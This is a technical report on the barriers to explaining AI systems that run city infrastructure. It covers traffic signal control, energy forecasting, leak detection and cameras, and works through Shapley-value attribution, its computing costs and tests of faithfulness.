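# Barriers to explaining the AI systems that run city infrastructure

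## City AI systems and the ways of explaining them

Many cities now run parts of their infrastructure with artificial intelligence (AI), software that mostly learns its task from data. It times traffic signals, forecasts how much electricity a district will need, flags likely leaks and faults in pipes and cables, and detects smoke, crowds or stopped vehicles in camera footage. Explainable AI is the field of methods that help people understand why such a system gave an output or how it behaves in general. The field has many methods, but it is less certain how far cities can use them. An explanation that a researcher can produce may come too late for a control room, misdescribe the model, or conflict with a contract, a privacy rule or trade secret protection.

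Explanations matter because these systems affect critical services and public safety. Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* that people who rely on critical city services need the reasons behind a prediction as well as a good prediction, partly to check that a decision is not based on race, gender or age. Gazis, Vavouras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Edge Computing for IoT-Enabled Smart Cities* that in crowd management and emergency response, an algorithm's output can directly affect public safety and whether a service keeps running.

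### How widely cities use AI

The broadest count comes from *AI-Powered Cities of the Future*, for which the research firm ThoughtLab surveyed 250 cities in 78 countries in the second quarter of 2024. Of these cities, 56% reported using AI (18% widely and 38% selectively), and another 35% had pilots or plans. Wide use was more common in large cities (43%) than in small ones (12%). Cities used AI for safety and security (42%), urban infrastructure (34%), mobility (30%) and the environment, including energy and water management (22%).

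These figures need some care because the cities reported them themselves, and ThoughtLab did the work with Deloitte, NVIDIA and ServiceNow, which all sell AI products or services. A city with one AI-controlled junction and a city with a thousand can both count as users. The figures are also more than two years old. The same cities expected wide use to reach 48% by 2027, so the share is probably higher now than in 2024.

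Figures for traffic signals are firmer, because junctions can be counted. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025), 36% of the state highway districts that run signals and 21% of local agencies use adaptive control, in which signals keep adjusting their own timing. Of these users, 86% of the districts and 55% of the local agencies have it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions. The answers date from the winter of 2023–24, and just under half of the local agencies approached replied, according to Aaron, Lynch and colleagues (2024) in *Intelligent Transportation Systems Deployment Tracking Survey*. Adaptive signals are also a minority in Bangkok, where 433 of the 578 junctions with signals still ran on fixed timings in February 2026, while 71 adjusted themselves using detector loops and 74 using cameras, according to The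 Thaiger's *Bangkok rolls out adaptive CCTV-AI traffic lights to tackle traffic*.

Adaptive control and AI overlap but are not the same. SCOOT and SCATS, two of the most common adaptive systems, calculate timings from detector data and traffic-flow models that engineers designed, so the American percentages include many signals that adjust their timings without machine learning.

There is less evidence on utilities. The American Public Power Association's *AI and Utilities* (2026) reports that community-owned American utilities have used AI for tasks such as forecasting load, analyzing usage patterns and detecting smoke near power lines. In KPMG's *Future of Power*, a survey from April 2026, 60% of respondents named load forecasting as an area where AI could help most with strained grids, and 53% named the rapid detection of grid anomalies. The survey measures what people in the industry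 hope AI will do, not how many utilities have such systems running.

### Four systems

Fixed-time traffic signals follow a timetable that engineers draw up from past traffic counts. Actuated signals lengthen or end a green by set rules when a detector registers a vehicle. Adaptive signals recalculate the timings continuously, and their controllers can act entirely on their own. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive controller built with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The controller takes in the number of stopped and moving vehicles in each approach lane and how many seconds of green the current movements have had. It outputs a probability for each of eight pairs of movements that can safely have green together. Before the controller selects a pair,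 the software rules out any that would cut short a minimum green or a clearance interval. During training, a program scores every step by the vehicles' total delay and adjusts the control policy, the rule that maps the state of the junction to an action, to reduce that delay.

Kwesiga and colleagues simulated a junction with ten approach lanes, which gives their controller 18 input numbers. Its neural network has three layers of 64, 128 and 256 units between input and output, or roughly 45,000 adjustable weights if the layers are fully connected. An engineer could read every weight and still not know why the controller is keeping a side street waiting. In simulation, the controller cut average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with a carefully tuned actuated signal. Kwesiga and colleagues still see several obstacles to overcome before learned control is ready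 for real streets.

Other kinds of AI control are already in use on city streets. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes a controller that has managed one busy junction since August 2025. It tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates the traffic up to ten times a second, and selects the best signal plan the rules allow, too fast for a person to approve each choice. ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* reports that signals in Beijing's Tongzhou District work junction by junction in quiet hours and as one regional network at peak times. The reason for a red light at rush hour may therefore lie several streets away.

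Cities can also use software that only advises on signal timing. Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how a junction's signals behave, then suggests changes. Vancouver, one of about 20 cities in the program, joined in July 2026. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that Google gets no connection to the signals and that the city's engineers decide on every suggestion. The director of Bangkok's traffic engineering office described the same division of labour to The Phuket News: "We collect data, Google analyses it and we adjust the signals." An explanation of a suggestion can help an engineer decide before anything changes, whereas explanations of a controller that acts alone mostly come afterwards, when somebody asks.

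Energy-demand forecasting systems use past consumption, weather forecasts, the hour, the calendar, and increasingly electric-vehicle charging to predict the load a utility should expect for each coming hour or day. Planners use the forecast to decide how much power to buy or generate, but a utility can also send it directly to scheduling software that acts on it without human involvement.

On a water or power network, an anomaly detector monitors sensor readings such as flow, pressure, voltage or temperature. It learns what is normal for a given place and time, and raises an alert when a new reading departs from that by more than a set threshold. For example, a steady inflow to a residential district at three in the morning, when almost everyone is asleep, suggests a burst pipe. McKinsey's *How AI-native public infrastructure changes how cities operate* describes a city with continuous checks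 on the cloudiness of water and the frequency of the grid, where much of the processing happens next to the equipment so that detection continues if the network connection fails. This is a consultancy's vision of a well-equipped city, not evidence of what cities have now. Usually, a member of staff reviews the alert and decides whether to send a crew. An alert doesn't identify the cause of the unusual reading, and the crew would want to know which sensor triggered the alert.

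A camera system that raises alerts takes in video and outputs a label, a location and often a confidence score. Salt River Project, an Arizona utility with 1.2 million electricity customers, has such cameras along power lines in forested areas. According to the American Public Power Association, the camera vendor's staff vetted images to train the system to tell wildfires from campfires and weather, and the utility's emergency team looks at the footage before acting on an alert. City surveillance often works the same way. Video monitoring was the leading use of AI for public safety in ThoughtLab's survey.

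Cameras also supply other systems. Transport for London's *TfL unveils ambitious five-year plan to cut congestion* (2026) mentions over 1,000 cameras whose software distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, taxis and lorries, which helps planners set crossing times. In San Anselmo and at 74 of Bangkok's junctions, similar detections go directly to the traffic signals. These systems use one model to detect vehicles and another to control the lights, and an explanation such as "the light changed because nine cars were waiting" covers only the second. If the vision software mistook a parked van for a queue, the explanation can describe the controller's decision accurately and still give the wrong reason for the change.

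### Kinds of explanation

In *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Smart Cities*, an explanation is an interface between people and a decision-making system, and it must be both understandable to people and a close approximation of the system. Researchers call the second requirement faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. The two requirements conflict because a shorter explanation is easier to follow but leaves more out.

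An interpretable model avoids the conflict because people can follow the model itself. For example, a signal might run on a two-question decision tree that checks whether more than eight cars are waiting on the side street and, if not, whether a late bus is among them. Anyone can work through the tree by hand, so no separate explanation is necessary. The tree may perform worse if two questions cannot capture what 45,000 weights can, but how much worse depends on the task.

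When nobody can read a model directly, software can compute a post hoc explanation after the model produces an output. One kind, feature attribution, gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. If a model forecasts demand of 410 megawatts instead of the usual 350, feature attribution might assign 45 of the extra 60 megawatts to the heat and 15 to the day of the week. Another kind, a counterfactual explanation, states what would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, it might state that a side street's traffic light would have stayed red if four cars had been queuing instead of nine. A driver or householder may find a counterfactual easier to use than feature attribution, provided it names something that could actually have been different.

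A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one. An engineer records several thousand of the controller's decisions, together with the inputs at each moment, then fits a short decision tree to reproduce them. If the tree agrees with the controller 95 times in 100, it is a useful approximation, but the other five decisions may well be the unusual ones that made somebody ask for an explanation. A surrogate can instead imitate the model only for inputs close to those of a single decision, as the widely used method LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does.

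Plain documentation is also a way of explaining a system, although it involves no computation on the model. It records what the system is for, what data went into it, the conditions it was tested under, where it is known to fail and who is responsible for it. Some public bodies publish part of this in an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms they use. A resident can learn from an entry that cameras control the signals on a given road, but not why one of those signals stayed red at 8.14 on Tuesday.

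That question is about one output, and many others are about general behaviour. Attributions and counterfactuals mostly help with the first kind and documentation with the second, while interpretable models and surrogates can help with both. A city needs both kinds of answer. When Kwesiga and colleagues trained their controller on a single traffic pattern, it coped with similar patterns but performed worse under very different ones. Explaining a single green light would not reveal that weakness; an engineer has to see how the policy behaves across many conditions. But a summary of general behaviour can hide what decided a single case. If a bus request decides one change of lights in fifty and plays no part in the rest, an average over the whole day will make buses look unimportant, which doesn't help an official handling a complaint about that one bus.

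### The Shapley value, worked through

Much of the research on feature attribution uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Applied to a model, it is an input's average contribution to an output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. SHAP is the family of methods that compute or approximate it for machine-learning models. For input $i$ among a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value is

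$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is therefore the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

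A traffic signal model might have two inputs, the queue on a side street and a request from an approaching bus. Such requests are common, and Transport for London's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management* describes how SCOOT gives buses priority, especially late ones. In this example, the model's chance of switching the side street to green is 20% when neither input is known, 50% with the queue alone, 30% with the bus request alone and 80% with both. The two inputs can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

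| Order in which the inputs become known | Queue adds | Bus request adds |
|---|---|---|
| Queue first, then bus request | 50 − 20 = 30 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| Bus request first, then queue | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

The method attributes 40 percentage points to the queue and 20 to the bus request, which together account for the full 60-point rise from 20% to 80%. The contributions always add up to the total change, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

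The 40 points are easy to misread, however, because they don't match the effect of either change a traffic engineer might try. Adding a queue alone raises the chance by 30 points, and removing the queue when a bus is also present lowers it by 50. The two inputs add 30 and 10 points separately but 60 together, and the formula splits the extra 20 equally between them. The meaning of "not known" also has to be chosen, because a model cannot run with an input missing. In practice, the software fills the gap with values from reference data and averages the results, so different reference data can produce different scores for the same decision. Each additional input also doubles the number of groups $S$, so exact values soon require a lot of computation.

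### From the model to the person

Six groups can use explanations of a city's AI systems. Control-room operators must decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to trust an alert or override a signal. Engineers maintain and adjust the systems and look for patterns in the errors. Officials approve purchases and answer publicly for the results. Auditors check from outside whether a system does what the city and its vendor claim. Vendors need explanations to find faults in their products, and they often control how much others can see. Residents live with the outcomes and may want the reason for a single decision, such as a camera alert that brought the police to them.

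Explaining a city's AI systems is difficult for technical, legal and organizational reasons. Software has to compute an explanation while it is still useful, and the explanation has to match what the model did. Both are harder for systems that control signals and grids, because every action changes the situation that the next action responds to. Camera systems are hard to explain because their input is a mass of pixels rather than a few named quantities. Even a sound explanation can expose personal data or help an attacker. The EU AI Act sets duties for those who develop and use certain systems, and data protection and public-records rules give people claims to information, but trade-secret protection can limit what they get. The city also needs a contract that entitles it to the explanation and an employee who can understand it. Finally, the operator, official or resident who receives the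 explanation has to be able to use it.

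## Computing explanations fast enough

Explaining a model's output usually takes more computing than producing it. A junction's traffic controller runs its model once to choose which light turns green. Software that calculates Shapley values for that choice has to test the model with various inputs missing, which can mean running it thousands or millions of times.

### Why exact Shapley values take so long

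Without a shortcut, software using the Shapley formula must compute the model's output for every possible group of inputs. Each additional input doubles the number of groups, so $n$ inputs form $2^n$ groups. Two inputs, a queue and a bus request, require only four outputs. The signal controller that Kwesiga and colleagues simulated has 18 inputs, which form 262,144 groups, and a model with 39 inputs has about 550 billion. At a million model runs a second, the calculation would take a quarter of a second for the 18-input model and more than six days for the 39-input model. Using 100 rows of reference data to stand in for missing inputs would make both calculations take 100 times as long.

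Some models, such as decision trees, have a structure that makes exact Shapley values much faster to compute, so $2^n$ is only an upper limit on the work required. Neural networks in general lack such a structure. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) classes computing exact Shapley values for them as #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient general solution.

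### Shortcuts and what they give up

Sampling works with any model. KernelSHAP, a common sampling method, draws some of the groups at random and looks for the scores that best reproduce the model's outputs for those groups. These scores are estimates, and improving them takes more model runs. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs per explanation to match the accuracy of their own method on data with 12 to 96 inputs. Better ways of choosing the groups brought this down to between 200 and 1,000 runs.

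For decision trees, TreeSHAP gives exact values without sampling. Many groups of inputs lead to the same leaf of a tree, and TreeSHAP counts them together instead of running the model for each. Its running time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ the depth (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026). Deeper trees take much longer because depth is squared and they usually have more leaves. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports tests on forests with trees up to 100 levels deep, in which TreeSHAP took as long as 1.7 seconds per case.

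TreeSHAP's values are exact only for a given way of filling in missing inputs. The faster version uses counts stored in the tree during training, and the slower one uses reference data. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, the faster version can explain two equivalent trees differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions also give different values when inputs are correlated.

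A pre-trained explainer does most of the computation in advance. Jethani and colleagues' FastSHAP trains a second neural network to output all the scores in one run. During training, a program repeatedly picks a case and a group of inputs, then adjusts the network so that its scores for that group add up to the change in the model's output. Training therefore doesn't require correct Shapley values. For 1,000 small photographs, KernelSHAP took 454 minutes and FastSHAP about two and a half seconds. Training took another 694 minutes, so FastSHAP saves time overall only after roughly 1,500 images.

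The scores are still approximations, and nothing guarantees that the score an operator sees is close to the true value. A city would also have to retrain the explainer whenever the vendor changed the model. Such a network is now less necessary for tree models. Nadel and Wettenstein's method computed Shapley values for three million cases with 127 inputs in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the best earlier method took 44 minutes.

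### What one explanation costs

The most detailed recent measurements come from network security. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, used a public dataset from a network of 105 connected devices, containing harmless traffic and 33 kinds of attack. More than half of the 46.8 million records were exact duplicates. Tolay removed these, along with identical records that had conflicting labels, so that no record could appear in both training and test data. This left 20.6 million records with 39 inputs each.

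Tolay then trained several models to tell attacks from harmless traffic. A single decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost each detected about 97% of attacks. The random forest averaged 150 separately trained trees of up to 20 levels. XGBoost built 300 trees of up to 8 levels one after another, so that each corrected the errors of those before it. A simpler linear model flagged 31% of harmless records as attacks, and Tolay did not time its explanations.

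| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless records flagged as attacks | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Time to explain 5,000 records | 5.643 s | 700.759 s | 1.471 s |
| Average per record in that batch | 1.1 ms | 140 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Time to explain one record alone | 1.3 ms | 126 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Overlap of the top five inputs after a small change (1 = identical) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

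The random forest took 476 times as long as XGBoost to explain 5,000 records, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Nobody could have foreseen this from the forest's prediction speed, because it classified all 5,000 records in 0.025 seconds but took 28,000 times as long to explain them.

The ratio of 476 will not hold everywhere. It comes from one run per model on one PC, and the gap shrank to a factor of 38 when Tolay explained records one at a time. The forest's deeper trees account for some of the difference, and software may account for more. Wettenstein and colleagues note that the standard SHAP package passes XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code for the faster version of TreeSHAP. Their new method for that code ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the old one on 12 test models. It was due in the release after XGBoost 3.2.0, and Tolay used 3.4.0. A city's forest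 model could therefore be slow to explain partly because nobody has optimized the program that computes its explanations.

Tolay also checked whether explanations stay the same when the input barely changes. For 100 records, Tolay made small changes to nine measurements, such as the traffic rate, and kept only the changed copies that the model classified the same way, with confidence within five percentage points of the original. XGBoost took the least computation to explain, but its explanations changed most. Typically, one of its five most important inputs was replaced by another. The random forest had the most stable explanations overall. An operator who sees different leading causes for two nearly identical alerts may wonder which to act on.

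### Readings every second and every five minutes

How fast an explanation must be depends on how often new readings arrive. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) uses data from a scaled-down water-treatment plant that recorded its sensors and actuators every second. The paper's detector is a neural network that takes in ten seconds of data at a time, 690 numbers in all, and estimates the probability of an attack on the plant. If it checks a new ten-second window every second, any explanation that takes longer than a second will be unfinished when the next window arrives.

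They compared KernelSHAP with their own method, ShaTS. KernelSHAP scored each of the 690 numbers separately, and the team added up the scores for each sensor. ShaTS first groups the numbers by sensor or actuator, so it has only 44 groups to score, and estimates those scores by sampling. The team tested each method with 500 to 8,000 sampled combinations of inputs and 10 to 320 rows of reference data. KernelSHAP missed the one-second limit in many configurations and ran out of memory in the largest. ShaTS met the limit in most configurations. Its running time stayed nearly constant when the team lengthened the window to 60 readings, because there were still 44 groups.

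The faster method was also better at locating attacks. Of the 21 attacks the detector caught, ShaTS ranked the right sensor or actuator first in 14 and KernelSHAP in 6. However, when ShaTS gives a score for a whole sensor, it doesn't show which of the ten seconds mattered. Finding that out takes another calculation with the numbers grouped by time. The tests also ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, which a pumping station is unlikely to have.

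A much smaller computer was enough in a South African cold store for apples. Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026), in *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, ran a neural network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, to predict the room's temperature at the next reading. Each prediction took about 555 milliseconds, mostly for passing messages and running the model. Explaining a prediction with SHAP took about 195 milliseconds more, and was done only when the model predicted that the room would leave its safe temperature range. Readings came every 300 seconds, so predicting and explaining together used about 0.25% of the available time.

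The researchers caused the temperature changes themselves in a controlled room, but the system ran live for 24 days. Flat batteries, a failed power cable and a network fault stopped its predictions for 79 hours in total. An explanation took a fifth of a second, which hardly mattered compared with those outages.

### A hypothetical city with 600 junctions

Suppose a city has 600 junctions, each making a decision every five seconds. It would need 120 explanations a second to explain every decision. That would take 17 machines at the random forest's rate in Tolay's test (7.135 explanations a second), or 3.5% of one machine at XGBoost's rate (3,398.84 a second).

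The XGBoost figure is based on large batches, and at 120 decisions a second, a batch of 5,000 would take 42 seconds to fill. Explaining each decision as it arrives would use about 40% of a machine. Collecting decisions for a second and explaining them together would use about 4%, judging by Tolay's time for batches of 100. Even with the random forest, each decision could be explained within the five seconds, so the problem there is the cost of the machines, not the delay.

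These rates come from intrusion detection on one PC, and a traffic signal model with different inputs and trees would have different rates. Many learned signal controllers are also neural networks, which TreeSHAP can't explain. Kwesiga and colleagues' network has roughly 45,000 weights. If sampling needed 2,000 groups per decision and 100 rows of reference data, explaining 120 decisions a second would take about a trillion multiplications a second. One modern graphics card can in theory do many times that, so a small neural network wouldn't necessarily be too slow to explain either.

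### Explaining fewer decisions, or explaining them later

A city can reduce the computation by explaining only some decisions, but the rule for choosing them can leave attacks unexplained. Tolay compared several rules on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records. Explaining only the records that the model flagged as attacks halved the work but left every missed attack unexplained, because the model had classified those records as harmless. Explaining only uncertain cases, with an attack probability between 40% and 60%, saved more than 99.5% of the work but covered almost none of the attacks. The model had confidently classified many of the missed attacks as harmless, so they fell outside this range.

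Tolay's best rule was to explain every flagged record, plus any other record whose attack probability was above a very low threshold, about 0.7% for XGBoost. Tolay set the threshold on separate data so that the rule would cover about 95% of missed attacks. The rule saved 15 to 23% of the work, depending on the model, or 28 to 32% if 90% coverage was enough. On the original mix of records, where about 95% were attacks, the saving at 95% coverage fell to between 1.7 and 2.6%. In a water network, by contrast, almost all readings are normal. If one reading in a thousand raised an alert, explaining only alerts would save 99.9% of the work, but an engineer investigating a burst that the detector missed would have no explanation.

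The city can fill that gap by logging the model's inputs and computing an explanation only when somebody asks for one. The 600 junctions would make about 10.4 million decisions a day, and if each decision had 18 four-byte inputs, a day's log would come to about 750 megabytes. Explaining ten disputed decisions would take little more than a second, even for the random forest. The log must identify the version of the model that made each decision, and the city has to keep that version and the reference data. Otherwise, the explanation may describe a different version from the one that made the decision, or use different values for the missing inputs.

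Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, tested another way of separating explanation from prediction. Small devices make the predictions, and nearby servers supply the explanations, reusing an earlier explanation when a new case is similar enough and has the same output. The average wait was 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for servers that computed every explanation afresh. The explanations scored 0.923 out of 1 for faithfulness, against 0.945 for a slower cloud system. They tested the system on factory inspection, vehicles and health monitoring, but not on city systems. They assume that people can wait between milliseconds and seconds for an explanation, and acknowledge that this would probably not suit real-time control.

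Auditors and officials answering complaints about past decisions can wait for an explanation, but an operator deciding whether to override a signal needs one immediately. Logging decisions to explain them later doesn't help the operator.

A model that is faster to explain avoids the delay. In Tolay's test, XGBoost matched the random forest's accuracy at a fraction of the explanation time, but it raised about 750 false alarms on 163,513 harmless records, compared with about 370 for the forest. Where every alarm sends out a crew, extra computers for the forest might cost less than the extra call-outs. Using fewer trees is another option. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial data in which going from 10 to 500 trees raised a forest's accuracy from 98% to 99% and made its SHAP explanations take 48 times as long.

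### Where computing time is a real barrier

Slow explanations are not much of a problem for demand forecasting. A utility that forecasts hourly or daily can wait seconds or even minutes for Shapley values, and computing them for tree models takes only milliseconds.

For traffic signals, computing time depends mainly on where the explanations run. A central server can probably handle a whole city if the models are small. A signal that acts on its own doesn't wait for an explanation, and San Anselmo's controller runs simulations up to ten times a second, too often for anyone to read an explanation of each one. Roadside computers have less capacity. *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems*, a survey by Karras, Giannaros and colleagues (2026), found that studies frequently put demanding explanation methods on small devices without accounting for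 delay, memory or energy use.

On water and power networks, computing explanations fast enough is hard if a utility wants to explain every reading from a detector that checks many sensors each second, particularly if it computes them on equipment at the site. Speed is mostly not a problem if the utility explains only alerts, because sending a crew to a leak takes far longer than computing an explanation. Some decisions in grid control rooms leave much less time.

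Cameras are the hardest case because, at 25 frames a second, software has only 40 milliseconds per frame. In tests by Jethani and colleagues, KernelSHAP took between 27 and 65 seconds for a single image, which is too slow for live footage and possibly even for one urgent alert. GradCAM, which uses the network's internal signals to highlight parts of an image, took about 20 milliseconds on the same graphics card. One such card could keep up with one or two cameras if it explained every frame, or many more if it explained only the frames that raised an alert.

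## Whether an explanation matches what the model did

An explanation that arrives in time can still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is hard to check because post hoc explanations are used for models nobody can interpret directly, so there is usually no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Data from city sensors make the problem harder.

### Why sensor data cause trouble

When attribution software fills in missing inputs, it often assumes that they vary independently of the others, but sensor readings usually vary together. *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) uses a year of readings from 498 detectors on England's main roads. The number of vehicles entering one stretch of road depends strongly on how many left the stretches before it, so when one detector reads high, its neighbours usually do too.

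Readings also depend on earlier readings, the season and the time of day. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) forecast a week of hourly electricity load for a grid in south-west Germany. They point out that a common way of computing SHAP values can give the model impossible inputs, such as 30°C in winter or a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon. The model was not trained on such inputs and may respond arbitrarily, but its responses still count towards the SHAP values.

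Sensors also fail. In Li and colleagues' data, about 10.5% of the traffic counts were missing, mostly from a small group of detectors, a few of which were out for whole weeks. The model received a constant in place of each missing count, plus a marker that it was missing. An attribution method treats that constant like any other input, so it can assign an attribution score to a detector that wasn't working.

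Finally, demand changes. A forecast of 410 megawatts may look high against last year's average of 350 but be normal once more residents charge cars at home. Scores that divide up the extra 60 megawatts would then explain a difference that no longer means much. Neither study tests how well explanations hold up after a sudden change in demand. Li and colleagues chose 2019 because it was the last ordinary year before the pandemic, and Hertel and colleagues' load data also end in 2019.

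### Two detectors, one of them unused

Suppose detectors A and B stand close together on the same road and always give the same reading. Each reading shows how far traffic is above or below its usual level, so both average 0, and both now read 10. The model outputs A's reading and does not use B's.

The output has risen from 0 to 10, and an attribution method has to divide those 10 points between the detectors. With two inputs, the Shapley value of A is

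$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(A,B)-v(B)]$$

The output is 0 when neither reading is known and 10 when A is known, with or without B. Only the fourth term, $v(B)$, the output when only B is known, is disputed. If the software replaces A's reading independently of B, it uses A's average, and $v(B)$ is 0. If it estimates A's reading from B's, which researchers call conditioning, $v(B)$ is 10, because the detectors always agree.

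| How the software fills in A's reading | Output when only B is known | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Conditioned on B | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Detectors rarely agree perfectly. If their readings are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, conditioning gives A a score of $10-5\rho$ and B a score of $5\rho$. At a correlation of 0.8, A gets 6 and B gets 4.

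Both answers are defensible. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that independent replacement is better for explaining a particular model, and conditioning for learning about the world that produced the data. They show that in a linear model, independent replacement gives each input a score equal to its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so an unused input always scores 0. In a test on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, they reset an applicant's inputs to the average, starting with the highest score. The predicted risk fell much faster when the scores came from independent replacement. In another test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and conditioning found more of those 40 than independent replacement did.

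A maintenance engineer may need either set of scores. The engineer needs the 10 and 0 to decide which detector to repair first, because the output depends entirely on A and would not change if B failed. An engineer who saw 5 and 5 might repair B first, with no effect on the output. But the equal scores are useful for finding a backup, because they show that B carries the same information as A.

Conditioning can also expose a fault. Suppose detector A breaks and reads 0 while B still reads 10. The model's output drops to 0, and independent replacement gives both detectors a score of 0, as if traffic were normal. Conditioning gives A −5 and B +5, provided the software still uses the relationship it learned when both detectors worked. The opposite signs show the engineer that the readings conflict.

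*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes independent replacement as much simpler to estimate, and recommends it for debugging because it separates the inputs a model uses from those that merely vary with them. Its weakness is that some substituted inputs lie far outside the training data, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates. In the detector example, the software tests the model with A at 0 and B at 10, which never occurs while both detectors work. This does no harm if the model simply copies A, but a large neural network's output could be meaningless.

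### Testing an explanation

One way to test faithfulness is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Researchers have turned this idea into several different tests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score for its output falls when the inputs named in the explanation are removed, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only those inputs remain, and a small fall is good. Infidelity measures whether the attribution scores predict the effect of changing the inputs:

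$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $I$ is a random change to it, $s$ is the model's score for the output, and $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores. The formula averages the squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. Lower values are better.

These tests can contradict each other. Suppose a leak detector raises an alarm if the reading from either of two pressure sensors drops, both readings have dropped, and an explanation names only sensor 1. The alarm still sounds with sensor 1 alone, so the explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency. The alarm also sounds without sensor 1, because of sensor 2, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of their three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite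 orders. They argue that an auditor therefore has to justify the choice of test by what the explanation is for. For instance, an auditor worried that an explanation leaves out a cause has good reason to choose comprehensiveness.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies removal tests to forecasts of grocery sales, which resemble demand forecasts in depending on the calendar and on past values. Across 30 sales series, masking inputs in order of their scores made the forecasts worse much faster than masking them in random order, and revealing them in order of their scores restored the forecasts faster. This is good evidence that the scores carry information about the model, but doing better than random order is a weak test, and an average over 30 series doesn't guarantee that any single explanation is accurate. Masking also creates unusual inputs, a weakness that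 removal tests share with the methods they test.

Researchers can also test explanations on artificial data for which the correct scores are known. Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 examples of electricity load from their own formula, with daily, weekly and yearly patterns, holidays and two inputs of pure noise. They then computed the correct scores from the formula. A standard sampling method for SHAP values gave the noise almost no importance, but its scores were off for past load, hour of the day and day of the week, which were three of the most important inputs. The scores from their own model, SHAPformer, were close to correct for every input except the month. SHAPformer is trained to forecast with some inputs hidden, so explaining its forecasts doesn't require substitute values for those inputs.

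The design of the comparison somewhat favours SHAPformer. Hertel and colleagues assumed that correct scores should look like SHAP values and account for the links between inputs, and they acknowledge that other assumptions could make other explanations valid. They also applied the standard method to a different neural network, which may have learned different patterns from the same data. If so, the standard method's scores could accurately describe that network even where they are wrong about the formula.

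Sampling also did badly in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), where KernelSHAP was substantially worse than every other method at explaining models of time series. That fits the water-plant tests, in which ShaTS located attacks better than KernelSHAP after grouping the readings by sensor.

Explanations of traffic forecasts can also be checked against the real conditions that detectors measure. Li and colleagues designed their model to score how much each detector's forecast draws on neighbouring detectors, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The score rose with measured traffic, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.86 depending on the day and hour. Its correlation with distance from London, which shouldn't matter, never exceeded 0.19. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the model calculates the score partly from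 each detector's own recent traffic.

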